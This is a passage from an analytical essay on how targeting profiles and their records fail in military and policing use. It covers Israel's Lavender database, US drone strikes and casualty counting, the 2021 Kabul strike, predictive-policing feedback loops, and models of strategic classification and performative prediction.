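The Israeli military rejects most of this. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says the database is not a list of people the military may attack, and that being in it can't be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target. Under its rules, a trained analyst must identify each target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. A military spokesman gave a similar account in a report carried by Space War. According to the report, it is unclear how much the distinction between a database and a target list matters, because Israel claims the right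 to attack any Hamas target, and a database of supposed members would therefore in effect list potential targets.

Much of the IDF's account concerns what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers treated a 20-second check as the independent examination the rules require. But the accounts contradict each other on whether there was a kill list and whether the military assessed civilian harm case by case.

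A talk by an Israeli officer supports part of the sources' account. In early 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists" that Israel had first used in Gaza in 2021. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and people made the final decisions. If the tool was Lavender or shared its technology, as Human Rights Watch believes, the scoring and the adjustable threshold have some support beyond anonymous testimony, but the brief checks and the figure of 37,000 do not. Human Rights Watch also says it couldn't document when the military used these tools or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

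The sources don't fully agree on the timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But general approval of Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another source said that the military added everyone on the lists to the tracking systems some weeks later.

The documentary *NAZA*, named after the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony in September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), it draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier reporting. One of the film's makers also wrote the +972 investigation, so the two are not fully independent. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military called the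 film riddled with factual errors and again denied letting AI select targets.

### Did the criteria drift, or did commanders choose them?

Calling this an accumulation of errors may be misleading if commanders chose to kill more people on weaker grounds. Experts make this objection in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch, for example, says the technology is a problem but that the way the military uses it comes down to "human decisions".

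The order of events supports them. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reports for the New York Times that the military's leaders loosened their rules at 1 p.m. on 7 October, while the attack was still under way, letting officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed but said that its forces had acted lawfully, according to Country News. Just Security separately quotes anonymous Israeli officials admitting that the military was hitting targets it would not previously have thought valuable enough to justify the risk to civilians. When the rules changed, no list had run out, and Lavender's lists would not be approved for about two weeks.

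The government also wanted more targets than the military had. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the military didn't have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said, "I don't care about targets." By 10 November the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets. Ben Daniel concludes that the intention to kill on a large scale came first and that AI supplied the means.

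The objection is therefore right about the largest changes. Commanders chose to include junior fighters and decided how many civilians could die with each one. The objection fits some of the later steps less well. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. In retrospect he thought this was a serious decision, and he said that such decisions were not made at high levels. Although somebody chose each step like this, quite possibly nobody chose the combined result.

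What officers knew about accuracy also matters. A commander who lowers a threshold after learning that only 60% of the added people are militants has chosen that error rate, while one who still relies on a 90% figure from an earlier list has chosen a longer list without knowing how much less accurate it is. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, finds no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. If there was none, the officers who lowered the threshold probably had little idea how many more mistakes they were accepting. Their ignorance is a weak excuse, because they could have checked another few hundred names.

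### A stricter standard in Pakistan

Standards can become stricter as well as looser. B. said that after the first week of the war the limit on civilian deaths for each junior militant fell from 15 to five. This made it hard to attack anyone whose whole family was at home, and the military later raised the limit again.

The tightening of the US standard for drone strikes in Pakistan seems to have lasted longer. In May 2013, President Obama announced a rule requiring near certainty, which replaced the "reasonable certainty" that officials had needed under President Bush. In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tried to measure the rule's effect with data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

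The researchers used regression discontinuity in time, which fits one trend to the months before a policy began and another to the months after, and measures the jump between them at the policy's start. Former officials told them that the stricter standard had come into use well before the announcement, so they set the start at July 2011. A statistical search also found a break in the casualty figures at that date.

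The researchers estimate that the standard prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike. In the raw figures, average civilian deaths fell from 11.9 a month before July 2011 to 1.7 afterwards. The average non-civilian share of deaths rose from 69% to 95%, although this depends on how news reports and officials classified the dead. The researchers also simulated what would have happened under the old standard and estimated that the new one prevented 320 civilian deaths in total.

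The evidence that the standard caused the improvement is weaker than it appears from these numbers. By the paper's most cautious calculation, a drop of at least 12 deaths a month would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the standard had no effect. When the researchers used four years of data on each side of the starting date, the estimated drop fell to about 8.5 deaths a month and that probability rose to 14%. They found no significant change at that date when they analysed strikes individually. Choosing the starting date partly from the casualty figures also makes a drop at that date more likely to look real.

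The timing also makes it harder to tell whether the policy worked. The strike that prompted the White House review took place in March 2011, only four months before the chosen date, and villagers reported that it killed 38 civilians. When an unusually bad month leads to a new policy, the following months tend to look better whether or not the policy works. Raman and colleagues had no comparison country to help rule out this effect, because the data for Afghanistan weren't good enough.

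The CIA was exempt from at least some of the 2013 rules, so it is also unclear how much of the standard applied in Pakistan. Raman and colleagues describe the new standard as requiring positive identification instead of suspicious behaviour. But the CIA may have become more careful about bystanders while remaining just as unsure who its targets were.

Even so, the civilian share of the dead fell, as one would expect if officials had raised the standard and passed up doubtful strikes. Strikes also became less frequent, going from about five a month to three, although the researchers found no sudden drop in July 2011. With a fixed profile, strikes should have become less precise as the pool of targets shrank, as in the four-round example. Raman and colleagues note that by 2011 the US had already killed the most threatening militants in Pakistan and that mostly lower-ranking ones remained.

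A stricter standard can also put an army's own soldiers at greater risk. In Afghanistan, the US general Stanley McChrystal introduced an award for "courageous restraint" to encourage troops to protect civilians even at greater danger to themselves. According to Raman and colleagues, the initiative saved civilian lives but led to more American deaths, and it soon failed.

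## How records come to confirm the profile

Officials can correct a profile only if they find out which of its matches were mistakes. A bank finds out when borrowers it approved stop paying. But an air force often never learns which of its strikes were mistakes, so its records can make a poor profile look excellent.

Suppose a profile flags 100 men in a remote valley, 40 of whom are militants, and the air force kills all 100. The dead can't answer questions, the missiles have destroyed their phones and papers, and investigators can't safely visit. The air force therefore lists each man as a militant unless someone proves otherwise. Relatives prove that 5 of the other 60 were civilians. The records show 95 militants among the 100 dead, so the profile appears to have a precision of 95%, although its true precision is 40%.

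If *p* is the true precision and *e* is the share of mistakes that come to light, then:

recorded precision = 1 − (1 − *p*)*e*

In the example, *e* is 5 out of 60, or about 8%. If a better profile raised the true precision from 40% to 90%, the recorded precision would rise only from 95% to about 99%. The records mostly reflect how few mistakes are discovered, so the air force could improve its figures by investigating less. If analysts also used the records to train the next profile, the 55 civilians whom nobody had cleared would serve as examples of militants. No public document shows the US training a profile on its strike records, but officials cited such records to defend the drone programme.

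### Counting men as combatants

*Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) describes how the Obama administration counted civilian deaths from drone strikes. According to several officials, the method in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence after their deaths proved them innocent. Since signature strikes were mostly aimed at men, the method classed most of their victims as combatants before anyone had looked into who they were.

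Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a top al-Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good". Heller lists both grounds among the signatures that never make someone a lawful target. The officials were therefore judging the dead by the same features that had reportedly helped to select them as targets.

The officials' logic may be reasonable as a guess about one person. If 80% of the men who travel with al-Qaeda commanders are militants, guessing "militant" every time will be right 80% of the time. But if officials count every such man as a militant, 100% of them will be militants on record, and nobody can use that record to check whether the 80% was right.

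The resulting official counts were very low. John Brennan said in a 2011 speech that a year of strikes hadn't killed a single noncombatant. A senior official later said the number of civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama was in the "single digits". By contrast, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's data for Pakistan show an average of about 12 civilian deaths a month in the period before July 2011. Three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane that they didn't believe the official number. Another official, outside the CIA, complained, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

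The only source for the rule is what unnamed officials told reporters. When Heller quoted it in Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes*, one reader warned that the wording might differ from any actual government document. Another pointed out that lawyers apply separate principles before a strike, so a rule for assessing damage afterwards needn't be the rule for choosing targets. Heller replied that critics could take officials at their word until the government disavowed them and explained its real position.

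The Director of National Intelligence later partially denied this, saying that the government did not consider all military-age males near a target to be combatants. The rule may have changed or never existed. The denial is also consistent with what the officials had described, a presumption that such men were combatants unless evidence showed otherwise.

The Director's figures for 2009 to 2016 cover 526 strikes outside the main war zones. They list 2,803 to 3,022 combatant deaths and 65 to 117 non-combatant deaths, which puts non-combatants at roughly 2% to 4% of the dead. For the same years, estimates by the research organisation New America and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism put the civilian share in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia at about 7% to 15%.

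The government attributes the gap to intelligence that outsiders lack and to false claims that militants spread through local media. Both explanations are plausible. But the independent counts may also be too low, because they rely heavily on news reports that quote anonymous officials. If an official tells a reporter that a strike killed five militants, the independent count can end up relying on the same presumption about men.

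### Operation Haymaker

The same presumption seems to have applied to bystanders in attacks on named people. In 2015 The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* published leaked slides about Haymaker, a US special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. The slides use "jackpot" for a successful hit on an intended individual and list the dead as EKIA, for "enemy killed in action". Over five months in 2012, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people and produced 19 jackpots. The campaign looks much more accurate when jackpots are compared with the number of airstrikes than with the number of deaths.

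| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpots per airstrike | 19 of 27 | 70% |
| Jackpots among the dead | 19 of 155 | 12% |
| Dead recorded as enemies | 155 of 155 | 100% |

The slides appear to present the 70% as the success rate. That figure would have been the same whether each strike had killed one person or twenty. It is unclear from the slides whether the 155 includes the jackpots. If it doesn't, the 12% would be 11%.

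The anonymous source who leaked the slides said that the military labelled men EKIA unless evidence showed that they weren't enemy fighters. The numbers come from the documents, but this account of the labelling comes only from the source. Many of the other 136 people may have been fighters, since a Taliban commander is likely to have armed companions, but the slides don't contain enough information to tell.

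In November 2012, a drone crew fired at a man they believed to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The military's summary already recorded one enemy killed in action while confirmation that the man was Munib was still "pending". NATO then announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib on a different day. Either the announcement misdescribed the drone strike, or the drone had killed someone else and the summary had recorded him as an enemy anyway.

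The campaign's 27 ground raids in the same five months captured 61 people, including 13 jackpots, and reportedly killed two. Interrogators can question a captive and release him if he turns out to be a farmer, so a raid preserves evidence that a missile would destroy. But the slides count only jackpots as successes, which gives raids a success rate of 48% and makes them look worse than missile strikes, even though raids left more people alive to identify.

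In other slides, the military did assess the campaign against its purpose of weakening al-Qaeda in the region, and called the disruption "marginal". It reported that strikes killed about one al-Qaeda target a year and that the group could easily recover.

### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The military at first reported it as a success. Later investigations make it possible to follow the mistake almost from start to finish.

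Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, had killed 13 US service members and some 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the American evacuation. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that in the 36 hours before the strike, his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further threats (U.S. Central Command, 2021). The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 that morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the military associated with ISIS-K, and drones followed the car for eight hours.

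The profile was in effect "a white Corolla that stops at this compound". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, so the stop at the compound was the main thing that set this car apart. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an engineer for a California-based aid organisation, and the strike team apparently didn't realise that one of his stops was its office.

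Through a lawsuit, the New York Times obtained 66 pages of the military's first investigation. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses them to show how the analysts interpreted Ahmadi's day. Later reporting and official reviews supplied the innocent explanations for his actions.

| What the analysts saw | How they read it | The later explanation |
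|---|---|---|
| The driver's party collected a bag at the compound | Contact with ISIS-K | Ahmadi was fetching a laptop from his boss's home |
| The car took an "erratic route" with many stops | An attempt to avoid cameras | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| Men carefully loaded containers into the boot | Explosives | Canisters of water for his family |
| A man approached the car in a courtyard | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
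| A large fireball followed the missile | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind it |

A bomber might well make several stops and load bags into a car, but so might anyone driving colleagues around Kabul, so eight hours of such observations added much less evidence than the strike team thought. One coincidence gave the team a better reason for suspicion. At about the time the men unloaded bags and jugs at the aid organisation's office, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.

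At 4:53 p.m. the team fired a missile at the car, which had stopped in a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The strike killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. Children had appeared on video from a CIA drone moments before the missile hit, but the warning did not reach the strike team in time.

That day a Central Command spokesman said that "significant secondary explosions" indicated a substantial amount of explosives in the car and that there were "no indications" of civilian casualties, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. But analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within 20 minutes of the strike. Within three hours they had reviewed the footage frame by frame and concluded that three children were dead, and an officer had told two senior commanders.

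A second statement later that day said the explosions after the strike might have caused civilian casualties. The fireball thus served as proof that the car was a bomb and as an explanation for any dead civilians. On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that procedures had been followed correctly and called the attack a "righteous strike" (Romo, 2021).

Journalists discredited the official account because they could reach the people who had known Ahmadi. On 10 September, the New York Times published an investigation based on video and interviews with more than a dozen of his relatives and co-workers. It found no evidence of explosives in the car. A week later McKenzie admitted the strike had been a "tragic mistake". He had ordered an investigation within 24 hours of the strike, and said it had drawn on some of the newspaper's work. Just Security doubts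 that journalists could have done the same for strikes in remote parts of Afghanistan, Yemen or Somalia.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises a further review by the Air Force's inspector general. He found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. He also stressed that the strike team had far less time than its reviewers. This is a fair defence of the people who fired, but a weaker defence of the statements made over the following days, after the analysts had already reported dead children.

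McKenzie maintained that the intelligence about the compound was good, because ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport from there the next day. Khan puts the launch site about 200 metres from the compound and reports that the rockets came from a white Toyota. So the intelligence may have described a real attacker's car, even though the strike team chose the wrong one.

If the missile had killed only the three men, in a valley no reporter could visit, the method described in 2012 would probably have recorded three dead combatants. The fireball would have counted as further confirmation. Just Security asks whether exploding gas tanks had also misled the military in earlier strikes, but nobody outside the military can answer that.

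### How often anyone checked

The best evidence on how the US military investigates its mistakes comes from its air war in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty Files* publishes hundreds of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian deaths. The newspaper obtained more than 1,300, covering airstrikes from September 2014 to January 2018. Investigators visited the site in only one of 1,311 cases, according to a passage quoted in Reason's *Will America's Military Reckon with the Reckless Murders Perpetuated by Its Drone*. Gulf News' *Pentagon documents reveal ‘deeply flawed’ US air war* relays a report that none of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action.

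Sometimes the military found the mistake itself. In Ramadi in November 2015, US forces bombed a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they took for an Islamic State position. The New York Times reports that when the military reviewed the footage, it identified the object as a child, who died in the strike.

In other cases, people discovered the mistake only by visiting the site. After one strike on a village, the Pentagon acknowledged that 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. The newspaper's reporters went to the village and concluded that the strike had probably killed more than 120 civilians and perhaps no fighters. The military had raised its count of civilians without questioning whether the rest of the dead were fighters.

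Critics say the military should regularly interview witnesses. The scholar Charles Dunlap replies that it does consider witness accounts and that eyewitness memory is often unreliable. He is right that a visit doesn't guarantee the truth, but an investigator who visits can also count graves, check names and see what a building was used for.

The files can't show how often airstrikes hit the wrong people, because the military opened an assessment only when somebody had reported civilian deaths. A strike that killed three farmers would have no file if nobody reported it. The assessments could still have revealed recurring errors, such as mistaking people for objects. But *The Civilian Casualty Files* (Khan, 2021) reports that military officials admitted they had never analysed the assessments together, so each error remained an isolated case.

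### Learning only from the selected cases

Even an organisation that investigates honestly may see outcomes only for the cases it selects. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an employer, who finds out how well people perform only after hiring them. Similarly, a parole board learns whether prisoners reoffend only if it releases them.

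A bank can therefore measure how many of its borrowers default, but not how many of the people it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, strike records omit the militants whom the profile missed. They also lack a reliable outcome for the people it selected, because they use the default label instead. Earlier selections also set the standard for later ones when the NSA tested SKYNET against phones already under surveillance.

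Police departments face selective labels when they use past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Ensign and colleagues distinguish reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers themselves find. A patrol can discover crime only where it goes. If software sends more patrols to a district, officers will discover more crime there, and the software will then predict more crime in that district.

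Lum and Isaac demonstrated the effect in 2016 by simulating drug policing in Oakland, California, with the program PredPol. They fed it the city's past crime records and compared the areas it targeted with an estimate of drug use based on public health data. As they added the crimes that the simulated patrols discovered to the records, the program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved substantially away from the estimated true rates. PredPol uses only past incidents and no demographic data, on the assumption that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while.

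### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A and each black ball for one in district B. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

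Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, and the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to either. The records start with 75 crimes in A and 25 in B, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more. Over the next 100 days, the officer makes about 75 visits to A and 25 to B, and discovers on average 7.5 crimes in A and 2.5 in B. The new crimes have the same three-to-one ratio as the old ones. The department might take this to confirm that A has three times as much crime, when the ratio is due to the officer visiting A three times as often.

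Even after many more patrols, the department does not learn that the districts are the same. If the urn starts with *r* red and *b* black balls, A's long-run share of the patrols is a random draw from a Beta(*r*, *b*) distribution, whose average is *r*/(*r* + *b*). With one ball of each colour, every split between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With three red and one black, A ends up with more than half of the patrols 87.5% of the time. With 75 red and 25 black, the share will probably stay close to 75%.

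When the districts differ, the model gives a more extreme result. If the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. But starting with one ball of each colour and ignoring chance, B's share would reach only about 91% after some 110 billion recorded crimes, so the result is a poor guide to what a city with two nearly equal districts would see in a few years.

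Patrols concentrate in one district faster when the differences between districts are larger or the model discards old data. Ensign and colleagues also ran a version in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, much as PredPol discards old data. If the last ball for a district disappears, the officer never goes back there. They used two Oakland districts with 609 and 7 past incidents, though estimated daily drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents. Patrols in proportion to drug use would have put 61% of the police in the first district, but within 1,000 simulated days the model was sending all of them there.

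### Correcting for where the patrols went

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. If crime is equal and residents in both districts report it at the same rate, giving their reports any weight eventually brings the urn to an even split. If crime is unequal, some error remains. When reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 66% of patrols, when the correct share is 61%. This error is modest, but the figure depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

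They also propose a correction for discovered incidents, in which the department records a smaller share of the crimes its patrols discover in districts it patrols more often. In the example of equal crime, A receives 75% of the patrols, so the department randomly discards 75% of the crimes discovered in A and 25% of those discovered in B. If patrols discover 75 crimes in A and 25 in B, it keeps about 19 from each. The new records show equal crime, and the patrols gradually move towards an even split.

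The same cancellation works for any split. If A's share of the patrols is *s*, the department records crimes in A at a rate proportional to *s*(1 − *s*) times A's crime rate, and in B at (1 − *s*)*s* times B's. These factors are equal, so the ratio of recorded crimes depends only on the crime rates. A department could apply this filter to PredPol's input without changing the program. In 300 simulations of a year of policing, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right ratio, though with a good deal of noise.

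However, the correction makes the department learn slowly when its records are most lopsided. If 99% of patrols go to one district, the department discards about 98% of all its discoveries. A district that receives no patrols produces no discoveries to keep. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers in A record twice as many offences per visit as officers in B for the same amount of crime, the corrected records will settle on a split of two to one.

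This last limit is the serious one for strike records. Weighting can correct for looking in some places more often than in others, but not for mislabeling what was found there. Any weighting of the 155 people killed from the air in those five months of Haymaker would still give 100% enemies. The military would first have to record unidentified people as unidentified, as New America does in its count for Somalia, which lists between 56 and 69 of the dead as "unknown". It would also have to find out who some of them were, for example by investigating a random sample of strikes.

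The people who could most easily supply the missing facts usually have little say over the records. LaCroix makes this point about predictive policing, where the communities most affected are least able to correct the system. Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues could have explained the laptop and the water on the day of the strike, but the military took 19 days to accept publicly that he had posed no threat.

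## How people change their behaviour once a profile is used

Bad records can hide a profile's faults even if nobody outside the agency knows about the profile. But once people learn or guess which features attract attention, many change them, and a profile that used to work may stop working.

The people the principal wants to find can drop the features, which raises the miss rate. Bystanders may also avoid or acquire the features, which changes the false positive rate. Suppose an air force watches for large gatherings in a district that has 100 a month, 20 of them held by militants (the numbers are invented).

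| Who changes their behaviour | Militant gatherings | Civilian gatherings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Militants only | 2 | 80 | 2% |
| Civilians only | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Both | 2 | 20 | 9% |

In the third row, the profile looks much better only because frightened civilians have given up three-quarters of their weddings, funerals and meetings. The profile looks worse when bystanders acquire a feature. For example, people in Gaza who changed phones and addresses because of the war may have raised their own scores.

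### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The US Air Force faced large-scale evasion in Laos. From 1968 to 1972 it tried to block the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads and paths that supplied North Vietnam's war in the South. In a programme called Igloo White, aircraft dropped rows of sensors along the roads to detect sounds and ground vibrations, and the pattern of these signals served as the profile of a convoy. Analysts at a computer centre in Thailand used the signals to work out a convoy's speed and direction, and aircraft then bombed the stretch of road where the analysts expected it to be. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) quotes an Air Force general who explained that the system never "saw" the trucks.

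The North Vietnamese destroyed some sensors and tried to set off others. According to the magazine, they drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, since one type of sensor detected people by their sweat and urine. Nalty (2005) suggests in the Air Force's official history, *The War against Trucks*, that they may also have played recordings of truck noise. Guides leading troops south pointed out sensors by gesture, and the soldiers hurried past in silence. Engineers built bypasses, and drivers travelled in the gap between the daytime and night-time air patrols. The North Vietnamese also moved some supplies without trucks, by floating drums down rivers and sending fuel through pipelines.

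The Air Force responded by laying sensors in wide bands across the valleys, to cover routes that drivers might switch to. It is hard to say who was winning because the Air Force's figures for its own success were so poor. In the 1970–71 dry season it claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,926 trucks, about six times the 3,375 that its analysts thought were operating in the network at any one time. This is possible, since crews could repair damaged trucks and North Vietnam could import new ones. But when gunship crews videotaped their attacks, photo interpreters could confirm at most half of the reported hits. Glare from fires and explosions blinded the cameras, so some of the unconfirmed hits may have been real.

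US intelligence agencies cut pilots' claims by 75%, which would leave about 5,200 trucks for that season. The magazine calls this discount arbitrary and cites an Air Force historian who found that the claims roughly matched North Vietnam's truck imports. But Nalty puts those imports at fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970, which fits the discounted figure better. Neither figure measures how many bombs fell on empty road because of a false signal. The general who ran Seventh Air Force operations doubted that anyone could prove the sensor-guided night strikes on convoys had destroyed a single truck.

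Evasion took a lot of labour, though. US intelligence estimated that more than 75,000 people worked to keep supplies moving. A profile can therefore serve its principal's goal even if it misses most of its targets, as long as avoiding it takes enough effort. In this case it didn't take enough. Nalty concludes that the bombing did no more than inconvenience the enemy, and in 1972 North Vietnamese tanks reached the South undetected by the sensors.

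How easily people can fake a feature depends on who is looking. *Communist Defense Against Aerial Surveillance in Southeast Asia*, a CIA study by Puchalla, notes that a crude dummy may distract a pilot flying past at speed. To mislead someone studying photographs, a dummy has to be realistic and have the right surroundings. The North Vietnamese painted bomb craters on one runway to make it look damaged, but the craters had no shadows or depth.

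They also made military sites look civilian, for example by putting thatched roofs on stacks of supplies and burying fuel tanks in a cemetery. An air force that responds by treating houses and cemeteries as suspicious will find some of these sites, but it will also put people living in real houses in more danger.

### Weddings and funerals

Militants have shared advice on avoiding drones. *Al-Qaida tipsheet on avoiding drones found in Mali* (Callimachi, 2013) describes a sheet of 22 tips, including camouflaging cars, that al-Qaeda's North African branch left behind when French forces drove it out of northern Mali. The group had expected an intervention that would use drones, and the sheet had appeared on a jihadist forum two years earlier. A former CIA analyst quoted in The Washington Times (2013) said the sheet showed an enemy "reaching across continents to share advice". A profile that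 had worked well elsewhere might therefore have been out of date the first time anyone tried it in Mali. But the sheet doesn't show how many fighters followed the advice, or whether it worked.

Civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas also changed their behaviour. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, drew on interviews with more than 130 people, including over 70 who had survived a strike or lost a close relative in one. According to The Express Tribune's summary, people had become unwilling to gather in groups, even for weddings and funerals, and were afraid to help the wounded in case a second missile followed.

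The March 2011 strike, which villagers said killed 38 civilians, helps explain this fear. According to Truthout's *whatever is left is just pieces of bodies and cloth*, more than 40 people had come to settle a community issue, and the Pakistani authorities knew about the meeting. Those present later said they had felt safe, although they could hear drones overhead. After that, an innocent purpose or official permission would not have reassured people much.

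According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Drones causing mass trauma among civilians,’ major study finds* (2012), Reprieve, which campaigns on the issue, suggested the study and helped the team find some of the people affected, though the report says Reprieve had no editorial input. The political scientist Christine Fair argues that the organisations behind this and similar studies oppose armed drones and that much of their research is not empirically robust. The interviews are good evidence that some people stopped gathering, and of why they did, but estimating how common this was would take a more representative sample.

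### Paying to change a feature

A militant who stops using a phone and a villager who stays away from a wedding both give something up to change how they look to an observer. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model this as a game in *Strategic Classification*. The first player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The second player, who represents the people being judged, sees the rule and changes their features only if the gain from being accepted outweighs the burden of changing. The first player wants the rule to give each person the verdict that is correct for their original features.

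Their opening example is a school that admits children by the number of books at home, which is strongly correlated with success at school. Parents who hear about this can fill an attic with unread books. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 families apply, five for each number of books from 1 to 200. Children from homes that start with more than 100 books will do well and the others won't, and buying books doesn't change how well a child does. A place is worth $400 to each family and a book costs $10, so a family will buy at most 39 books to get in.

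| Minimum number of books | Families who buy books | Admitted | Admitted who won't do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101, before families know the rule | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 101, after they know | 195 | 695 | 195 |
| 140, after they know | 195 | 500 | 0 |

With a minimum of 140, the school admits exactly the right children again. But the families who now buy books are the ones with 101 to 139, whose children already deserved places. Together they spend $39,000 on 3,900 unread books. If a family can't afford the books or doesn't hear about the rule, its child loses a place. The villagers who stopped attending funerals similarly gave something up to avoid being mistaken for people they weren't.

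A better defence is to choose features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing its link to malicious software defeats the purpose of sending it. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of how hard it was for spammers to change each feature were quite inaccurate.

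The school's calculation was easy because there was one feature and every book had the same price. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for a broad class of costs like this, but proved that with more general costs even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. No efficient method exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which is widely doubted. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the more modest aim of finding a rule that no small change would improve is also intractable under a similar assumption.

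### Retraining until the rule stops changing

Many principals wait for new data and retrain rather than try to predict how people will respond. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study the effects of this retraining in *Performative Prediction*. Their framework covers any case in which using a rule changes the data, including the outcome itself. For example, a bank that considers a customer risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default.

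Let θ be the rule's settings, *D*(θ) the data that result from using it, and ℓ(*z*; θ) the penalty for its error on a case *z*. A rule θₛ is stable if no other rule would do better on the data that θₛ itself produces:

θₛ minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases from *D*(θₛ)

The best rule, θₒ, does better on its own data than any other rule does on *its* own data:

θₒ minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases from *D*(θ)

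A stable rule can still need fixing, which a principal may miss because retraining gives back the same rule. For example, suppose the school starts with a minimum of 101 books, later learns how every applicant did, and changes the minimum only if another would have made fewer mistakes on that year's data. In the first year, 200 families report exactly 101 books, and 195 of them bought books to reach that number. A minimum of 102 would have kept those 195 out and lost only five good pupils, so the school adopts it. Families then buy enough books to reach 102, and the school moves to 103.

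This continues until the minimum is 120. Of the 200 families now reporting exactly 120 books, half have children who will do well, so a stricter rule would exclude as many good pupils as bad ones. The school stops there and wrongly admits 100 children every year, although a minimum of 140 would produce no mistakes. The school can't see this in that year's records, where a minimum of 140 would seem to reject 195 good pupils, because their families have had no reason to buy more books yet.

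Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable rule if:

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the rule changes slightly, γ how sharply the penalty curves upwards around the best settings, and β how quickly the penalty's slope can change as the settings or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, less than 0.1% of the distance remains after ten rounds. Under similar conditions, the stable rule is close to the best rule when people respond only weakly. The theorem doesn't cover the school, because its accept-or-reject decisions make the penalty jump. Every minimum from 120 to 140 is stable there.

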